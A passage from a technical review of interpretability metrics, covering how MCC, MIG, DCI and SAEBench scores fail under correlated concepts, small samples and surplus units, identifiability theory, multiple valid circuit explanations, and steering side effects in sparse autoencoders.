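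Every score failed at least one test. The table gives the overall verdicts, including one for T-MEX, a newer score based on statistical tests of independence.

| | Correlated concepts | Missing concepts | Surplus units | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| R² | Passes | Partly passes | Fails | Passes |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly passes | Partly passes | Fails | Partly passes |
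| MIG | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly passes |
| T-MEX | Partly passes | Fails | Fails | Partly passes |

### Correlated concepts

Suppose there are two concepts, and a network stores their sum in both of its units. Nobody can recover the individual concepts from the sum. If the concepts have a correlation of ρ, each unit's correlation with each concept is

√((1 + ρ)/2).

MCC is 0.71 when the concepts are unrelated and 0.97 when their correlation ρ is 0.9, although the network is the same in both cases. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC also approaches 1 for less extreme mixtures as the correlation approaches 1.

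MIG has the opposite problem. When each unit was a perfect copy of one concept, and there were at least five concepts, MIG fell from about 0.8 with unrelated concepts to about 0.2 with a correlation of 0.99. (It should have been 1 to begin with, so even the easiest case involved some estimation error.)

The two-coin example shows why correlation lowers MIG. Suppose a network stores coin A in one unit and coin B in another, but the coins land on the same side 90% of the time. The unit for A then carries 0.53 bits about B, and MIG is 0.47 instead of 1. DCI disentanglement calculated from mutual information falls even further, to 0.07. DCI calculated from a probe can remain at 1, because a probe with access to both units can predict each coin from that coin's unit alone.

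MIG measures the information correctly in this example, because the unit for A does reveal a lot about B. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network mixes the two coins together. The same problem is likely with language, where many concepts tend to occur together.

Joshi and colleagues also criticize DCI disentanglement for falling almost to 0 when units mix concepts even moderately. They consider this too harsh because a linear probe can still recover every concept. But a low score for mixed units is correct for someone who wants to know what a single unit means.

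### Missing concepts

Suppose a network encodes one of ten independent concepts perfectly and drops the other nine. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 in such cases as the sample grows. Their version of these scores weights each unit and each concept by its total importance. No unit helps to predict the nine dropped concepts, so they have no weight in either average, and both scores depend only on the one unit that encodes the remaining concept.

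Informativeness falls to 0.1 because it averages prediction quality over all ten concepts, and one prediction is perfect while the other nine are no better than guessing. MCC stays at 1 because it counts only the concepts that are paired with a unit.

The paper isn't consistent about DCI. One of its charts shows perfect disentanglement with nine of ten concepts missing, as the proof predicts, but the discussion of the experiment describes a steady decline. The difference may come from how the importances are scaled. Some probes, such as many based on decision trees, report importances that always add up to 1, even for a concept they can't predict. With such a probe, if only one unit remains, it is assigned all the importance for all ten concepts, and disentanglement is 0. If five units remain and the importance for each dropped concept is spread evenly among them, disentanglement is 0.35.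 Two researchers who both report "DCI" could therefore get disentanglement scores of 1 and 0 for the same representation.

A network can sometimes drop a concept without losing information. Joshi and colleagues use the example of an electrical circuit, where voltage equals current times resistance. If the list of concepts includes all three, a network that stores only current and resistance has kept all the information. None of the scores distinguished this from a real loss of information. MCC was 1 in both cases, and the other scores fell even when nothing was lost.

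R² and DCI disentanglement did better when the missing concept depended on just one other concept, for example as its cube. MIG and InfoMEC, the set of three scores from Hsu and colleagues, fell in this case too. In theory, MIG should rise, because dropping the redundant unit removes a tie for the most informative unit. So its fall is probably an estimation error, perhaps because cubing a concept pushes most of its values into a few bins.

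### Surplus units

Joshi and colleagues then increased the number of units from about the number of concepts to ten times as many. When the extra units were plain copies of the others, MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement stayed the same. (Exact copies reduce MIG to 0, as an earlier section explained.)

When every unit was a mixture of all the concepts, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per concept to about 0.80 with ten, even though the units were just as mixed. This is probably because a large set of random mixtures includes some that happen to consist mostly of one concept, and the probe relies on those. With five unrelated concepts, the best of eight random mixtures typically has a correlation of about 0.7 with a given concept, and the best of 50 about 0.9.

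This matters for sparse autoencoders, which have far more units than there are labeled concepts. A high disentanglement score may only show that the autoencoder has enough units for a few to match the concepts well.

Some scores fell when several units encoded each concept together, as a sine and a cosine encode an angle. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per concept to about 0.65 with ten, although the concepts remained fully recoverable. MIG and InfoMEC fell similarly, but DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 because each unit still related to only one concept.

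### Noise and small samples

In the last test, Joshi and colleagues replaced the units with random numbers. This noise scored 0.83 on MCC when there were half as many units as samples, and about 0.95 when there were equal numbers of each.

As with binned estimates of mutual information, the error comes from picking the best of many chance matches. With m units and n samples, the largest chance correlation is typically about

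√(2 ln m / n).

For the case that scored 0.83, they predict 0.48, which corresponds to 10 units and 20 samples. They attribute the difference to approximations that work poorly for such small numbers. That explanation seems insufficient, because random numbers of this kind should score only about 0.4 with 20 samples. The measured 0.83 may therefore come from a smaller sample.

Their formula suggests that the number of samples matters much more than the number of units, so MCC is least reliable when there are only a few dozen labeled inputs. For 4,096 units and 8,192 samples, the predicted score for noise is only 0.05, even though the ratio of units to samples is again one half. With 400 samples, the ratio is about 10 and the prediction is 0.20. They conclude instead that the ratio determines the problem, and that MCC is unreliable when the ratio exceeds 0.1.

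R² stayed close to 0 for noise because it tests the probe on inputs it hasn't seen. DCI disentanglement rose moderately when samples were scarce. The MIG and InfoMEC scores for noise were also clearly above 0. With only 50 samples, MIG and InfoMEC's modularity score produced no result. Joshi and colleagues recommend at least 500 samples for scores based on probes or mutual information.

All these tests used concepts with continuous values, such as position or temperature. Many concepts in language are either present or absent, so the exact numbers may differ for them. The coin example shows that correlation is a problem for MIG with both kinds of concept.

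### An audit of scores for sparse autoencoders

With a real language model, nobody knows the true list of concepts. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for other ways to check the scores in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The audit covered six tests:

- Sparse probing measures how accurately a probe can predict a concept from the few units most closely related to it. The original version uses 5 data sets.
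- The sae-probes test does the same with 113 data sets and more careful training of the probes.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR) switch off units and measure the effect on probes.
- RAVEL uses the units to change one of the model's beliefs about something, such as a city's country, without changing others.
- Autointerp asks a language model to describe a unit, then checks how well the description predicts when the unit is active.

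Most of these are not information scores, but the audit is still relevant because sparse probing with a single unit measures almost the same thing as the first term of MIG, using accuracy instead of bits. Several of the tests also depend on the same steps as DCI and MIG: collecting labeled inputs, training probes, and searching a long list for the best units. A problem in one of these steps can affect both kinds of score.

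Chanin first ran every test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. This autoencoder had about 65,000 units and came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The standard deviation ranged from about 0.1% of the average score for sae-probes to 39% for TPP with 10 units switched off. On a smaller autoencoder, it reached 42% for TPP with 5 units. The TPP percentages are high partly because these scores are close to 0, so a small absolute change is a large percentage.

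Chanin calculates that when two autoencoders are compared after one test each, their scores should differ by at least 3.93 standard deviations. The factor is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The minimum difference is 0.008 for sae-probes with 5 units and 0.086 for SCR with 500 units.

The second check was whether the scores could distinguish between autoencoders during training. Chanin trained four very different autoencoders and tested them at 28 points. SCR and TPP with 500 units got worse as training went on, which would imply that training an autoencoder makes it less useful. The scores' rankings of the four agreed moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 between pairs of scores.

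Chanin then trained four autoencoder designs, identical except for one setting, three times each. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.08, so their rankings of the designs were almost independent. Even the 1-unit and 10-unit versions of sparse probing had a rank correlation of −0.4. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those 7 measure the autoencoder's basic operation, such as how accurately it rebuilds the model's activations.

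With only four autoencoders in each group, these correlations are rough. A low correlation may also mean that the four similar designs were about equally good. But researchers usually compare small variations like these, so the choice of score can determine which design ranks first.

The third check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on them, each with 4,096 units, and measured how closely each unit's output direction matched a true feature. This measure is related to MCC, but it compares directions instead of samples, so a small sample can't inflate it.

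Sparse probing tracked this measure fairly well. With 16 units, the rank correlation was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of features that the autoencoders could be expected to learn. But an autoencoder could get a near-perfect probing score and still match the true features only moderately well. Nearly all the autoencoders had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, while their match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

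TPP with 10 units had almost no correlation with true quality. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with 10 units and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 units, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real autoencoder, the part that rebuilds the activations, so that each unit wrote to the wrong direction. The scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp stayed the same within the noise, because these tests never use the decoder. DCI and MIG don't use it either, so shuffling it wouldn't change their scores.

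Random weights lowered the scores, but by less than one might expect. In a reduced version of sparse probing, the real autoencoder had an accuracy of 0.858 and the random one 0.744. Someone who saw only the 0.744 might think the random autoencoder had learned something.

### When the scores can be trusted

These failures don't make the scores useless. Joshi and colleagues argue that each score makes assumptions about the data and the representation, and that one can predict its failures from those assumptions. When the concepts are independent and there are as many units as concepts, they consider MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement all reliable. Together with Chanin's results, their advice amounts to these conditions:

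- The list of concepts is complete, and no concept on it follows from a combination of others.
- The concepts vary independently. If they don't, R² is safer than MCC or DCI.
- There are as many units as concepts. If there are more, researchers should use several scores and compare the results with those for a representation of matching size.
- There are enough labeled inputs, which means at least 500 for most scores and, by Joshi and colleagues' rule, ten per unit for MCC.
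- A random representation with the same number of units and inputs scores much lower.
- The difference between two representations is larger than the difference that a new random seed can produce.

A sparse autoencoder for a language model can't meet the first three conditions in normal use. Nobody has a complete list of the model's concepts, many of the known ones are correlated, and the autoencoder has thousands of units for every labeled concept. Researchers can meet the other three with enough work. For an autoencoder with 65,000 units, ten inputs per unit would require 650,000 labeled inputs, although the formula for noise suggests that 10,000 would keep the MCC score of random units to about 0.05.

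AlignSAE, which has one slot for each concept, comes closer to the third condition than a standard autoencoder does. Its MIG on the second task is 0.031 higher than the standard autoencoder's. Repeating the calculation with new seeds and with random units would show whether that difference is larger than the noise.

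## Does a high score show that the right concepts have been found?

A high score proves little if a different set of concepts would have scored just as well, even with a complete list of concepts, plenty of data and no estimation error. Statisticians study this as the problem of identifiability. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data.

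One of their examples is a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then prints "heads" if the number is 0 or more. The share of heads depends only on μ/σ, so someone who sees only the printed results cannot tell a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, however long the program runs.

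Researchers usually relax the definition to allow harmless differences, such as listing the same concepts in another order or measuring them on another scale.

### Two descriptions that fit equally well

A café's daily sales of tea and coffee vary independently, and both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. To keep the formulas short, measure each from its average, in standard deviations. A network sees only how much water and milk the café used each day, and it learns to store tea sales in one unit and coffee sales in another. A second network, trained on the same records, stores

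total = (tea + coffee)/√2 and surplus = (coffee − tea)/√2.

On a graph with tea and coffee as its axes, this amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees.

The joint density of tea and coffee is

p = (1/2π) e^(−(tea² + coffee²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the center of the graph. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so the total and the surplus are also independent and normally distributed. Any amount of water or milk that one can calculate from tea and coffee, one can also calculate from the total and the surplus. The records therefore fit both descriptions equally well.

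The total has a correlation of 1/√2 with tea sales. For normal variables, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which here is half a bit. The same holds for every other pairing, so each unit of the second network carries half a bit about each drink. The two units together still determine both sales figures exactly.

Suppose a researcher sorts all the values into 20 equally filled bins to calculate MIG. Binning lowers the half bit slightly, by the same amount for both units. The table compares the two networks.

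| | Units store tea and coffee | Units store total and surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness with a linear probe | 1 | 1 |
| MIG, labels are tea and coffee | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement and completeness, same labels | 1 | 0 |
| MIG, labels are total and surplus | 0 | 1 |

Total information can't distinguish the two networks, because each representation is an invertible recoding of the other. Output completeness can't either, because an explanation that gives the total and the surplus predicts any output exactly as well as one that gives tea and coffee. MIG and DCI do distinguish them, but only by using labels that someone supplied, and the last row shows that different labels reverse the ranking.

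A high MIG therefore shows that the units match the labels, but not that the labels are the right concepts for explaining the model. For example, if the network uses its units to decide how many staff the café needs, the total of tea and coffee may be closer to the real reason for its output than either alone.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about their electrical circuit, in which some quantities follow from others. They argue that the right list of concepts depends on the task and that nobody can determine it from the representation alone.

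### An impossibility theorem

The café example relies on the symmetry of the normal distribution. If sales of each drink were instead spread evenly over a range, the days would fill a square on the graph, and rotating the axes to show total and surplus would turn the square into a diamond. An extreme total would then be possible only with a surplus near 0, so the total and the surplus would no longer be independent, which would be a reason to prefer tea and coffee as the concepts.

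Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such traces. If the data are an invertible linear mixture of independent concepts, and at most one concept is Gaussian, the data determine the concepts up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues say the proof goes back to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

Allowing nonlinear mixtures removes this guarantee. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, because from any two variables one can compute a new variable that is independent of the first. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, and together with height it determines weight. One could also keep weight and compute the height percentile among people of the same weight. The variables within each pair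 are independent, and both pairs reproduce the data. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call the result absurd, because independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as one of the hidden concepts.

Locatello and colleagues proved a version of this for disentanglement. Let z be a list of two or more independent concepts whose joint distribution has a density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z (formally, ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

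The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each concept's value with its percentile, which makes every concept uniformly distributed.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of the standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the result, using a matrix with no zeros. As in the café, this leaves the distribution unchanged but mixes the concepts.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

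With a 45-degree rotation, a day at the 90th percentile for tea and the 50th for coffee becomes a day at the 82nd and 18th percentiles of two new concepts. The new concepts fill the same square as the old ones because f bends the square rather than rotating it rigidly. There are infinitely many such matrices, and therefore infinitely many such functions.

A method that learns without labels uses only the data, which are the same whether z or f(z) produced them. Its representation can match one of these two sets of concepts, but then every unit mixes the concepts of the other set.

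The theorem covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a method with suitable built-in assumptions could exploit. The theorem shows that, without such assumptions, unlabeled data can't confirm that a network has found the right concepts. It doesn't show that any particular network has failed to find them. It applies only to independent concepts, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also doesn't apply to scores that use labels, such as DCI disentanglement and MIG. If the labels are z, these scores can reveal that a network has learned f(z) instead.

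### What perfect DCI-ES scores identify

Suppose labels are available and a representation has as many units as there are concepts. Eastwood and colleagues proved that if disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) are both 1, the table of importances has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column, so each concept has its own unit. Informativeness (I) and explicitness (E) then determine how closely the units match the concepts.

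| Scores equal to 1 | What the units contain | Example from the café |
|---|---|---|
| D, C, I and E | The concepts, apart from order and sign | Coffee and minus tea |
| D, C and I | The concepts, apart from order and an invertible change to each one's scale | The cube of coffee and the cube of tea |
| I and E | An invertible linear mixture of the concepts | Total and surplus |

(Scale doesn't appear in the first row because Eastwood and colleagues first give every unit and concept the same mean and variance.)

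This is a certificate in the strict sense, but only under demanding conditions. The probe's predictions must be perfect, and interpreting explicitness this way requires the weakest probe to be linear. For nonlinear probes, the function from units to concepts must be invertible and differentiable, and a unit can have an importance of 0 only if the probe doesn't use it at all.

A neural network probe can fail the condition on importance if its importances come from SAGE, which Eastwood and colleagues use. SAGE measures a unit's average contribution to accuracy, so a unit that helps on some inputs and hurts on others can average 0 even though the probe uses it. The importances of a random forest don't have this problem, but a random forest isn't invertible. So neither kind of nonlinear probe is sure to meet all the conditions, although a linear probe with perfect predictions does.

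The result is weaker when there are more units than concepts. In an earlier section's example, one unit represents coin A, another represents coin B, and a third records whether they differ. A probe that uses only the first two units gets perfect D, C and I scores, even though the third unit repeats information from those two in another form. Perfect disentanglement and completeness guarantee even less when informativeness is imperfect, since Joshi and colleagues found that both scores can approach 1 when a network drops most of the concepts.

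The proofs also don't cover scores slightly below 1. If someone rotates the café's axes by 1 degree and measures importance by a linear probe's weights, disentanglement falls from 1 to 0.87, and at 10 degrees it is 0.39. If they measure importance by mutual information instead, the same rotations give 0.999 and 0.93. A disentanglement of about 0.9 can therefore mean that the units are off by 1 degree or by more than 10, depending on how the researcher measures importance.

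In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this reading to sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used a grammar to generate sentences with four labeled concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high, but completeness was low. A probe generally needed about 10 units before its accuracy on a concept stopped improving. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders identify the concepts up to a linear transformation, but not individually.

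Strictly, the proofs don't support the first half of that conclusion, because the scores were not exactly 1 and the autoencoders have far more units than there are concepts. The results do show that a simple probe can read all four concepts from the units, but many other sets of units would pass the same test, including any invertible linear mixture of these.

### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

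Researchers have responded to the impossibility theorem by seeking extra information that would distinguish the right concepts from others that score equally well. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner use an additional observed variable, such as time or a class label, that changes how the concepts are distributed.

In the café, the day of the week could play this role. Suppose coffee sales always have a variance of 1, while tea sales have a variance of 1 on weekdays and 4 at weekends. Tea and coffee sales are still independent on both weekdays and weekends. The total and the surplus are independent on weekdays but have a correlation of −0.6 at weekends, so someone who knows which days are weekends can reject the rotated description. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that extra variables or patterns over time can make even general nonlinear models identifiable, if the concepts' distributions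 change enough.

Another approach uses pairs of inputs that differ in only a few concepts. If only tea sales change between two days, one unit changes in the first network and both units change in the second. A method that selects the representation in which the fewest units change will therefore select tea and coffee. Interventions can produce such pairs. For example, closing the tea counter for a day changes tea sales but not coffee sales, as long as nobody who wanted tea buys coffee instead.

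But the answer is only as reliable as the assumption. If a café promotion persuades tea drinkers to switch to coffee, the surplus changes but the total doesn't. Looking for the fewest changes would then lead us to choose the total and the surplus.

Mueller and colleagues tested this approach on language models. One autoencoder they tested, the SSAE, learns from the differences between the activations for two inputs. Its designers had proved that such sparse changes are identifiable, a guarantee standard autoencoders lack. The SSAE's MCC, the average correlation between concepts and their best units, stayed about the same when the researchers made two concepts more correlated in the training data, as the theory predicts. The SSAE was the best or close to the best of the methods that learn without labels. But the scores were still far from perfect, and probes trained with labels did better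 until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9.

One can also restrict the mixing function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that with two concepts, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the function preserves angles and some further assumptions hold.

### Concepts found after training

The problem is slightly different when explaining an existing model, because the representation is already fixed and the researcher only chooses directions within it. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most of the jack-o'-lanterns in its training data have dark backgrounds, so darkness is part of the reason for the mistake. An explanation can reveal this only if it separates darkness from the other concepts that tend to appear with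 it.

They assume that the model's activations e are an invertible linear mixture of the true concepts z, so e = Dz, with as many activations as concepts. A method identifies the concepts if the directions it finds always recover z, apart from order and scale. The table shows when four methods can do this.

| Method | How concepts may be related | How concepts may be distributed | What else must be true |
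|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated | Unequal variances | The model encodes them in perpendicular directions |
| ICA | Independent | At most one Gaussian | None |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Any | Any | Small changes to different concepts affect different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | Any | Any | Small changes to different concepts affect the image in perpendicular ways |

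The last two methods are new. Darkness and jack-o'-lanterns are correlated, so neither PCA nor ICA has a guarantee for them. The new methods instead use how concepts affect an image. A bird's wings and legs usually occupy different pixels, even if large wings and long legs tend to occur together. The pixels a concept affects can change from one image to the next, as long as different concepts don't affect the same pixels within an image.

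The new guarantees also require a "faithful" encoder, whose output is unaffected by any change to the image that the concepts couldn't have caused. In tests on hundreds of trained models, the new methods matched the true concepts up to 29% better than competing methods.

The certificate these results offer comes from the assumptions and the method, not from a high completeness score. Anyone relying on it has to argue that the assumptions hold for the model in question. That would be harder for a language model, because the new methods depend on small changes to pixels, and a word can't be changed by an equally small amount.

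### Many perfect explanations of one small network

The discussion so far concerns concepts behind the data. An explanation of a network's computation might be easier to identify, because researchers can inspect every weight and run any experiment. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual criteria then leave only one explanation.

Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network was small enough for the researchers to list the candidate explanations and test them one by one, using two strategies.

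In the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

In the algorithm-first strategy, they started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value from another input, made the corresponding replacement in the network, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. They tested only two algorithms. Both matched perfectly, and they found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

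Each of the 85 circuits predicts the network's output without error, so each would have an output completeness of 1. The tests with replaced values are stricter because they check the effects of changes inside the network, but they didn't produce a unique answer either.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

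To try something larger, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list all of its circuits, so they examined only the last few layers, which have three neurons each. Those layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any circuit that works in the earlier layers could continue into any of those circuits.

The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because the search counts a circuit with one unnecessary connection as different from the same circuit without it. XOR is also an easy test to pass because it has only four input combinations. But neither point explains how two different algorithms could both match the same network perfectly. Choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation also left more than one candidate.

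### Neuron groups in pretrained language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) did this for groups of 12 neurons, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. Yavuz was responding to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons made a language model name Simba instead of Scar as the killer of Simba's father in *The Lion King*.

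Yavuz tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on 20 questions of this type, which require an intermediate answer (Simba) to reach the final one (Scar). For each question that a model could answer reliably, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across the three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

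The whole group was seldom necessary. In half of the 28 cases, one or two neurons were enough. In 17 of them, Yavuz found two subsets with no neurons in common, each of which changed the answer without the other. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases in which the model had only a small preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 in which it had a larger one. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.)

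This supports part of what Méloux and colleagues found. A group of neurons that changes an answer need not be the only one, even in a general-purpose model. But it doesn't show that rival algorithms fit the model equally well. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, so a group that pushes the answer more than twice as far as necessary can often be split into two parts that are each sufficient. That would also explain why separate groups were more common when the model was less sure of its answer.

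The models are small by current standards, and Yavuz searched only among 12 preselected neurons, so the results can't show how many alternatives exist elsewhere in the model. Yavuz also cites stronger evidence from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which found sparse circuits with different structures that all reproduced a large language model's behavior on the same task.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass several tests without containing the expected information. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed the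 lead by no more than about 1%, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons affect the answer, but there is no sign that they encode which capital is correct.

### Does it matter if several explanations are correct?

Méloux and colleagues raise the objection that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people to predict or control the model.

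The comparison fits the café well but the circuits less well. Anyone who knows the total and the surplus can calculate tea and coffee sales, so choosing one description loses nothing. Two circuits that use different neurons, however, are not translations of each other. If someone deletes one to stop a behavior, the other may still produce it. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues disabled the heads in GPT-2 small that usually copied the name, other heads took over.

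Even for prediction, the 3,209 circuits for handwritten digits are known to agree only on the images used to test them. They might disagree on a smudged digit or a letter, and their shared perfect score gives no reason to trust one over another on those inputs.

Méloux and colleagues suggest two stricter criteria for people who need a single explanation. One would require an explanation to account for everything in the network, with a causal justification for each part it leaves out. The other would require it to pass several different kinds of test. No one has yet shown that these criteria would leave only one explanation.

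The objection therefore holds for some uses. Someone who only wants to predict ordinary outputs can accept any explanation that predicts them reliably. Someone who plans to remove a dangerous capability, or to offer an explanation as evidence about a model, needs to know whether another explanation with the same score would lead to a different decision.

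## Does a high score predict what happens when the model's features are changed?

Someone who changes a model's internals to remove a behavior needs to know what the change will do. Researchers calculate mutual information, MIG and the DCI scores from the values they record in the model's units on ordinary inputs. An intervention instead sets a unit to a value the researcher chooses and runs the rest of the model from there. The recorded values may not be enough to predict the result.

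### Information without effect, and effect without information

Suppose a network receives the result of a fair coin toss and outputs it. Two of its units store the result, but only one is connected to the output. Each unit carries a full bit of information about the output. Flipping the connected unit always reverses the output, while flipping the other has no effect. Because the two units have the same value on every input, any score calculated from recorded values is the same for both, however much data there is.

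The opposite happens in a network whose output is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, A and B, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The output is 1 half the time whether A is heads or tails, so A alone carries 0 bits of information about the output, and the same is true of B. Yet flipping the unit for either coin always flips the output. A researcher who kept only units with high information about the output would keep the useless copy in the coin-reporting network and discard both of the units that determine the output in this one.

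Even perfect scores for the whole representation don't show how changing a unit will affect the output. If a network stores A in one unit and B in another but outputs only A, then MIG and all four DCI-ES scores for quality can be 1, although changing the unit for B doesn't affect the output. Mueller and colleagues suggest that with perfect disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness, one could predict the effects of steering by simple extrapolation. This also assumes that later layers use each unit for the concept it encodes, which the scores don't measure.

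With a sparse autoencoder, a high DCI or MIG score may also fail to predict the effect of changing a unit, because the change affects the model only through the decoder, which both scores ignore. In Chanin's shuffled autoencoder, changing any unit would move the model's activations in the wrong direction.

### Steering one concept moves others

Mueller and colleagues tested whether good scores predict good steering. Steering means boosting a unit to push the model toward a concept. They reused the two language models from their identifiability test, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and the same generated sentences, 382,459 for training and 1,007 for testing. The labels covered voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active,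 present, positive and about science. In some training sets, positive sentiment and science occurred together more often than by chance.

As well as the SSAE, which learns from the differences between two inputs, the researchers trained three types of autoencoder on both models:

- ReLU autoencoders penalize the total activity of their units.
- Top-K autoencoders keep a fixed number of the most active units and set the rest to zero.
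- SpADE autoencoders activate a unit according to how close the activations are to a point it has learned, which suits concepts with irregular shapes.

The autoencoders had high disentanglement, meaning most units responded to only one concept, so the researchers predicted that steering a unit would not affect the other concepts. The autoencoders also had low completeness, meaning each concept was spread over several units. The researchers therefore expected that if steering failed, it would be because it changed the unit's own concept too little.

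To test this, they found the unit that correlated most strongly with each concept value, such as "science", and set that unit to five times its highest recorded activation. They also added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that only the steering could change the result. Probes on the model's final layer then measured how much the log-odds of each concept value changed.

Two ratios summarize the side effects. Selectivity is a unit's effect on its own concept value divided by the sum of its effects on all values of the other three concepts. Independence is the same effect divided by the sum of the effects that the other concepts' units have on that value. Both use absolute effect sizes and can exceed 1. The table gives averages, with the best case in parentheses, for two levels of correlation between positive sentiment and science. It omits SpADE, for which the paper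 reports no ratios.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
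| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every average selectivity is below 1, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect. No single side effect was necessarily larger than the intended one, because each unit has seven to nine unrelated values. At a selectivity of 0.29, the average side effect is 0.4 to 0.5 times as large as the intended effect, and at 0.84 it is about 0.15 times as large.

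The prediction failed in an unexpected way. Steering moved the intended concept despite low completeness, but it also moved other concepts despite high disentanglement. More correlated training data didn't consistently make these unintended changes worse.

### Effects that add up

One possible explanation was that units interfere with each other. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two units at once and comparing the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect matched the sum almost exactly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

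Additive effects can still be unselective. Suppose the unit for science raises the log-odds of science by 4 and of positive sentiment by 2, while the unit for positive sentiment raises the log-odds of science by 1 and of positive sentiment by 3. If steering both units raises each by 5, the effects add up perfectly, but each unit also affects the other's concept. Someone can predict the combined effect from separate interventions on the two units, but not from the DCI scores.

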